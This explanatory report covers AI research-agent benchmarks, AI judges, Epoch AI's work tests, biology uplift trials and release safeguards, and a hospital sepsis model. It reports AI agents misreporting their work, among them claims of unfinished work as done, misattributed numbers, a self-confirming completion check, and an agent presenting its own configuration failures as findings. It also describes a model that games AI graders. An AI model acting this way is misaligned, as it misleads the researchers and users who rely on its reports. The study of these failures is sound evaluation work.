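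The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. For example, one draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the best outcome requires the new method to match the older methods' final accuracy on at least four of the five functions, using at most half the measurements on each.

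Each rubric covers three conditions. Integrity means the paper truthfully reports what the agent did, so a reader can trace its numbers to the logs. Completeness means the agent submitted everything the task required, including code and records. Sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's standard for success.

The agents received all these requirements at the start, along with the original paper, its code and data, and web access. They had no time limit. For six tasks they could use a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which are made for heavy AI and scientific computing, and for the other nine they could use a 16-core server. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to review its work, until it judged the submission complete or had done five rounds.

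GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine agents, was also the judge. It graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if it got the top rating at least three times. The strict rule requires a submission to meet every criterion, and under it 21 submissions passed on integrity, one on completeness and none on sufficiency. A looser rule requires 90% of the criteria for each condition. The table shows how many of its 15 papers each agent passed.

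| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even under the looser rule, at most eight of the 135 submissions can have passed all three conditions, because an agent's full passes cannot exceed its lowest count in the last three columns.

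### What the agents got wrong

In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Nearly all (128) lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, and 83 missed the scientists' targets for the results.

Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or finished. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script left out one of the settings. The agent then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the same script, so the program reported all 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

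In 34 cases, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new method for modeling the forces between atoms, found that the method did worse than the existing one on all three additional metals, and reported this honestly. A human scientist might reasonably have done the same. Nobody has carried out these follow-ups, so nobody knows whether every target is achievable. Some of the failures on sufficiency may therefore be due to an idea that doesn't work.

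The agents may also have stopped too early. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the published submissions, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median working time was only 1.3 hours per task. An agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones, so a later deadline alone would probably not have helped. But the restarts relied on agents to notice their own unfinished work, which they did badly. Giving each agent the judge's list of unmet criteria and asking it to meet them would better test what it can do with good elicitation.

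### The chance of meeting every criterion

Suppose a rubric has 40 criteria, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 40 only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The real rubrics are longer, averaging 79 criteria per submission, 17.6 of them about integrity, based on Alfaqeeh and colleagues' totals. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time would pass fewer than one submission in 50. It would need to meet each one 99.1% of the time to have an even chance of passing.

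The same calculation comes fairly close to the actual results on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Expected to meet all, if independent | Met all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 12% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | under 0.1% | 0% |

These agents, especially GPT-5.6 Sol, passed more papers than they would have if they had met or failed each criterion independently, because their failures were concentrated in some submissions. For the other two conditions, GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of about 61 criteria per submission. At that rate, if the criteria were independent, a submission would meet all of them less than once in 50,000 attempts. A score of zero was therefore almost certain, and an agent that met only half the criteria would also have scored zero.

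Strictness makes sense for integrity, since one false statement about a central result can make a paper worthless, but less so for completeness, where a missing log can fail a submission whose science is sound. No scientist has written these follow-ups, so there is no human score for comparison, and a good paper by a careful researcher might also fail one of the 79 criteria.

### Separating calculation from research

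*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 tasks. 42 physicists based the tasks on research they had already done, so the numerical results have reference values. An agent receives a short brief, like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and must find a method itself. It then submits a paper, along with numbers that a program can check. The benchmark distinguishes essential criteria, called "blockers", from desirable ones.

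To pass, the numbers must be right and the paper must meet every blocker. A submission that passes gets a quality score based on the desirable criteria:

quality = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (2 Σ *w*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how well the paper meets criterion *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the physicist gave it, from 1 to 10. If a paper partly meets a criterion of weight 3 and fully meets one of weight 1, its quality is 100 × (3 + 2)/8, or 62.5. A submission that fails the numerical check or any blocker gets zero. The clinics' developer could grade medical notes this way, so that a wrong dose would fail a note however well the rest was written, while poor layout would only lower its quality score.

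You et al. tested 22 models in 26 set-ups, each of which tried every task three times. The best set-up passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. That is far below GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on set calculations, but the problems also differ, so the gap does not measure the difficulty of research alone. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that its main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in physics knowledge and errors in execution mattered less. This suggests that the agent can usually do a calculation but is worse at deciding which calculation to do and whether to believe the result.

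The pass rate alone cannot show this, because an attempt can fail through a wrong number, a weak paper or both. But the benchmark records the numerical check separately from the rubric, so anyone with the full results can count the attempts in which the numbers were right but the paper failed.

### When the judge is also a contestant

Neither benchmark could have relied on people to grade everything, because judging research means reading the paper, the code and the logs, and then answering dozens of questions about them. To check their AI judge, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers and asked what was wrong with the follow-ups. The AI judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether the follow-ups had achieved their goal.

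The judge did less well on criticisms of scientific quality and impact. The rubrics covered 75% of 73 such criticisms, and the judge agreed with 64% of those covered, so it identified fewer than half of the total. It once gave a paper high marks for engaging with earlier work because the paper compared its method with many others. The scientist had complained that the comparisons never explained why the new method took the form it did.

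This check began with criticisms, so it was better suited to finding faults the judge had missed than good work it had wrongly failed. The papers also came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check could not show whether GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers too leniently.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed.

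| Maker of the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The Claude judge also rated OpenAI's agents the most honest, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't explain their lead. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 submissions this could be due to chance. You et al. also found that Claude Opus 5.5, used as a second judge, was more lenient towards its own model family.

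In both Into the Unknown and BenchBench-Protocol, changing the judge altered the scores much more than the ranking. Most papers would probably still fail on integrity under a different judge. Claude passed seven of the 24 sampled submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed. At that rate, about 81 of the 114 failures would remain, although the sample was not designed for this estimate.

The total of zero full passes is slightly less certain. Lee and colleagues had both judges grade 52 submissions four times each. For 51 of the 52 (98.1%), Claude gave the same verdict all four times on whether the submission met all three conditions. It must have given the remaining submission a full pass at least once.

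### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A paper can fail on integrity because the agent invented a result, or because it ran the experiment and reported the result wrongly. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings or other numbers, and 53 of the 211 had no proper support. The agent's files contained 47 of these 53 values, but for a different experiment, measure or run. When the sample was weighted to represent all the reported results, these misattributed values made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

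One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the agent's files that value came from a run of the baseline, the version used for comparison. Another reported that a technique multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the duration of a step in seconds. The six values that appeared in no file were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a number without saving it.

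The official judge's verdicts show a similar pattern. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code, but only 1% of those on whether the agent had typed in a result instead of computing it. One typical fault was claiming ten repetitions of an experiment when the logs showed nine.

A misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, but it is easier to prevent. A program could insert each value into the paper directly from the results file, so the agent would never have to copy it. Some integrity failures come from poor record-keeping, and a better set-up could reduce these without a better model.

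Finding these errors afterwards is harder. A program that searches the agent's files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. Claude Opus 5.5, given the text around each number and the three best-matching entries from the files, still accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file, and tests whether slightly different values would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported, but it certified only about a third of all supported numbers, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

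Their program also exposed a possible gap in the rubrics. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the judge's criteria for tracing numbers, but the program certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Each rubric has only two or three such criteria, which tend to cover a paper's headline results, so an agent can satisfy them and still make many mistakes in the rest of the paper.

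### Epoch AI's own work

To find out how well a model would do their work, companies and laboratories often start with public rankings. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

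Epoch AI's tests of whether models can do its staff's work go back to *how close is ai to taking my job*, in which a researcher tried to hand over some of his own tasks. The later tests use rubrics that describe what Epoch expects of an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. No model reached the employee standard on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work is done, because models tend to meet the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

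The finding that no model met the standard partly depends on which tasks Epoch kept. It removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks therefore make the models look less useful to Epoch than they are.

The index would have been a better guide in the October round, when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% and had similar index scores, which Lee gives as 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But a prediction from the October results that models with equal index scores do Epoch's work equally well would have been off by 17 points in November.

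The index averages over different kinds of ability, so a single score doesn't show where one model is stronger than another. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on mathematics but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Even separate scores for each subject would leave out much of what Epoch's staff do. Hong and colleagues point out that public benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. Models did comparatively well on Epoch's coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while a staff designer made a simple chart.

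The 17-point gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from just above zero to about 34 points.

Other tests of professional work can rank models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, despite its weak software engineering. The tasks differ from Epoch's, and the grading method may matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.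 If so, benchmarks with AI graders would overrate it compared with grading by Epoch's staff. Having people and an AI grade the same answers would test this explanation.

A general index can still help a company or laboratory narrow its choice to a few models. To choose among those, the company or laboratory would have to test them on a sample of its own work and have the people who normally review that work grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

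## From biology questions to a laboratory trial and a release decision

Epoch AI could test models on samples of its own work, but a developer worried about misuse cannot, because the work is dangerous and the developer doesn't know the people who might attempt it. In early 2025 the main evidence on biology came from written tests, and the results looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialities. Yet in a laboratory trial that summer, novices who could use o3 and similar models completed a set of virology tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. About a month before that trial began, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4.

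### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 94% figure comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions are about problems that arise in virology experiments, and some include images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not consult colleagues or language models.

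The experts averaged only 22.1%, mainly because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, their score would mean judging about 81% of statements correctly. A score of 58%, which Claude Mythos 5.1 reached in September 2026, would mean judging about 93% correctly.

Troubleshooting was a sensible ability to test because scientists learn it mostly at the bench, so a beginner normally needs a willing expert's help. A model that cannot answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to replace that expert. In an essay for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, a researcher from the laboratory trial explains that companies used to rely on low biology scores to help rule out risks. They lost that argument once models scored higher than the experts.

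A high score does not establish that a model can help a novice do laboratory work. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and had already selected the relevant details. A novice must notice which details matter, know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and then do the work by hand.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, tested those missing steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran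 without the classifiers, or filtering programs, that normally block dangerous requests.

Every participant received four hours of training in using language models and worked in a stocked laboratory with a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks resembled parts of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot multiply on its own, which makes it safer to study. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

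Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The reported *P* value of 0.759 means that if AI had made no difference, at least four of the nine successful people would have been in the AI group about 76% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for individual tasks.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
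|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells (*P* = 0.059), where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group (*P* = 0.025). However, one result below 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers have compared several tasks in two sets of participants.

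Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

### What nine completions can show

With only nine completions, a real effect could easily be missed by chance. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

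The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. To detect that effect 80% of the time, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks in one statistical model, though they chose this analysis after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability of some benefit. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely for novices like these using models from mid-2025.

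The trial might overstate what novices could do alone, because the laboratory supplied the materials and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It might also understate what models could contribute, because training lasted only four hours and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

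### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez and colleagues' later study of the notebooks weakens the explanation that completion rates were low because laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded. That is 21% of the 56, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, but it is 41% of the 29 people whose notebooks showed that they had used a plan that could have worked.

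If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

Developers can correct bad advice in a new model much more easily than they can teach manual skills to someone they have never met. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift.

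Newer models still make mistakes when they plan harder work of this kind. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% overall and failed 14 of 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. Most failures did not come from missing basic knowledge. An experienced biologist would routinely check for the errors that ruined the plans, but a novice would be less likely to notice them.

### What the forecasters expected

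Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
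|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their medians imply that AI multiplies success by about 1.3, close to the estimate from the combined analysis, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

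The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters then predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Most lowered these predictions because they had just learned that their earlier forecasts were too high. The new forecasts could be too low if bad advice was the main obstacle and models have since improved.

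### Answers on a screen and scripts for a robot

AI helped novices much more when the work was done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but models working alone often scored higher than the novices using AI.

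VCT was one of the eight benchmarks. A novice can score well on such a test by repeating a model's correct answer, but in the laboratory the novice has to act on that answer, and mistakes can accumulate over weeks. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the fourfold improvement is a poor estimate of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work.

A robot can do some of the manual work. In one *ABC-Bench* task (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs for a robot that measures and mixes liquids to join pieces of DNA. Nine human experts, given up to five hours each, averaged 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten runs.

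Liu and colleagues then ran programs written by an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini, on a real robot using a harmless commercial kit. All three experiments produced the right DNA. A person told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages, which the model used to correct its programs. Three successes in three attempts show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 37%.

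Participants in the AI group of Active Site's trial could also use o4-mini. Many of them failed because they chose the wrong DNA, whereas the robot experiment supplied the right DNA. The robot result shows that a model can direct one well-documented step when someone has prepared everything else. A trial that let novices use such robots might find more uplift than Active Site did.

Most other trials with people have been too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one laboratory study with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten in which the AI group did somewhat better. One person can decide the outcome of such a trial. The AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 in a planning exercise without laboratory work. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical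 Report* (2026), one participant who used Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection used the exercise to inform its release decision, but acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant.

### A trial of last year's models

Active Site's trial held its last session in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, according to METR, and setting it up had taken a team of four more than a year. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

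The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT. In its essay, METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. It proposes at least two large trials a year, each covering several models. Companies would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show what a given benchmark score means in a laboratory.

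This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a trial found a problem. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do so, but one that publishes its model's parameters, or weights, cannot recall the copies and so needs stronger evidence before release.

### Releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The company's policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the stricter level applies if a model reaches a capability threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A model can therefore move up a level because the company cannot rule out a capability, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

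The relevant threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own biology trial, which had eight to ten people per group. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary level, ASL-2, and Opus 4 under ASL-3. Zhang and colleagues report that such trials contributed to the decision on Opus 4.

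Under ASL-3, separate programs check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around these checks, and protects the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out files as large as the weights.

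Anthropic could act quickly because it had begun preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, even though that model did not need the stricter level (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It also kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Active Site's trial later included Opus 4, but the result could not have met that condition. Participants moved freely between models, so the trial provides little evidence about any one of them. The interval also reaches 2.62, which does not rule out substantial help.

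### The system cards of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic no longer tried to settle this question before each release. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, so it treats the model as if it does and applies the safeguards.

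The second threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold because it produces few original ideas, has poor strategic judgement and tends to make errors that only experts would catch, but Anthropic still restricted its use for some advanced biology.

VCT is now of little use for either decision. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%, all far above the experts' 22.1%. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%. How Anthropic ran the test affected the scores as much as which model it tested.

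The CB-2 decision therefore depends heavily on expert opinion, which varied widely. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but it estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated test, so the model's score may understate its ability. It also criticises the small number of experts and the lack of any disclosed third-party check. OpenAI, by contrast, had SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

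The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports further progress. In one exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is applying a fixed standard or adjusting it with each model.

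### When the answer key is classified

In biology, a developer can read the test questions and hire experts who know the answers. But governments classify much of the important information about nuclear weapons, so a company cannot lawfully write an answer key and its staff may not recognise a correct answer. Anthropic has therefore worked since 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The agency's specialists test the models and share only general findings.

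This separates the government's specialists, who know the answers, from the company, which knows how to get the best performance from its model. A good test needs both kinds of knowledge. If the specialists report a low risk, the company may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or needed better tools. Outsiders had the same difficulty with CritPt because its answers were private.

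Public physics tests are an uncertain substitute. A model trained without secret documents may still be able to work out some secret facts from published ones. Strong results in theoretical physics make this more plausible, but they do not show how much of a weapons problem a model could solve.

The agency could publish the number of questions in a classified test, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how often it refused, all without revealing any answers. Company staff with security clearances could also help the agency set up the model. Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's grading, but they could judge whether the test conditions allowed the model to perform at its full ability.

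### The price of precaution and of proof

Deciding whether to add safeguards does not require proof that a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it gives dangerous help, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, a probability above 1% is enough to justify prevention. A trial that finds no statistically significant uplift can still leave the probability far above 1%.

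The outbreak forecasts give a rough idea of *H*. Forecasters' median estimate of the risk for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. For an outbreak that causes $1 trillion in losses, that increase adds $4 billion to the expected loss. If a developer thought there was a 5% chance that its model provided such uplift, effective safeguards would be worth about $200 million for that year alone. The true figure could be much lower, because safeguards can fail and people can turn to other models. It could also be higher, because $1 trillion is the minimum loss from such an outbreak.

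Safeguards largely burden people with legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older model took over whenever the safeguards detected a risky topic. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they affected under 5% of sessions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% two months later, which means most of the original blocks had stopped requests that the company was later willing to allow. Work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

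Anthropic now also releases a second version, Mythos, with fewer restrictions. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use it, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This makes the restrictions less of a burden for researchers who pass the checks, but the rest have to wait or use a more limited model.

Waiting for proof risks harm that is harder to reverse. Anthropic could relax Fable's filters within two months, but nobody can undo an attack or recover stolen weights. Good safeguards can also take months to build, so a company that starts building them only after a trial finds a danger will have to delay its next release or leave users with an unprotected model.

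A company can justify adopting safeguards as a precaution more easily than relaxing them, because relaxing them requires very strong evidence to rule out a capability. Suppose a company would relax its safeguards if a trial showed that AI raised novices' success rate by less than half. With completion rates near 6.6%, the trial would need about 660 people in each group, even if AI had no effect. For a task that 55% of people complete, such as growing cells, about 40 per group would be enough, but success at that task is much weaker evidence that someone could make a weapon.

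A company could decide before a trial which tasks and results would lead it to relax or tighten the safeguards. Publishing those criteria in advance would also answer Mowshowitz's question about the threshold.

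## A hospital sepsis alarm used before outsiders had tested it

Hundreds of US hospitals began relying on the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had tested it adequately, whereas Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. The Epic model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. In a test published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their own hospital.

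Epic Systems makes medical records software that includes a model for predicting sepsis. The software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The sepsis model is far simpler than a language model. It takes a weighted sum of facts from a patient's record, using fixed weights, and converts it to a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. The records were private and the model was proprietary, so in practice only people at a hospital that used the model could test it.

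### What the Michigan test found

The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The table scales their results to 1,000 hospitalisations, rounded so that the rows and columns add up.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
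|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, here 22 of 66, or 33%. Specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag, here 775 of 934, or 83%. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, was only 12% (22 of 181), so about seven of every eight alerts were false. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis, was 95%, little better than the 93% a hospital would get right by assuming that nobody would get sepsis.

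Staff had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the 22 patients the model caught. About five had not received them in time, so a hospital would have had to respond to roughly 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

Unlike all these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Cacioli applied to language models' confidence, does not depend on the alert threshold. Here it is the probability that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without. Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

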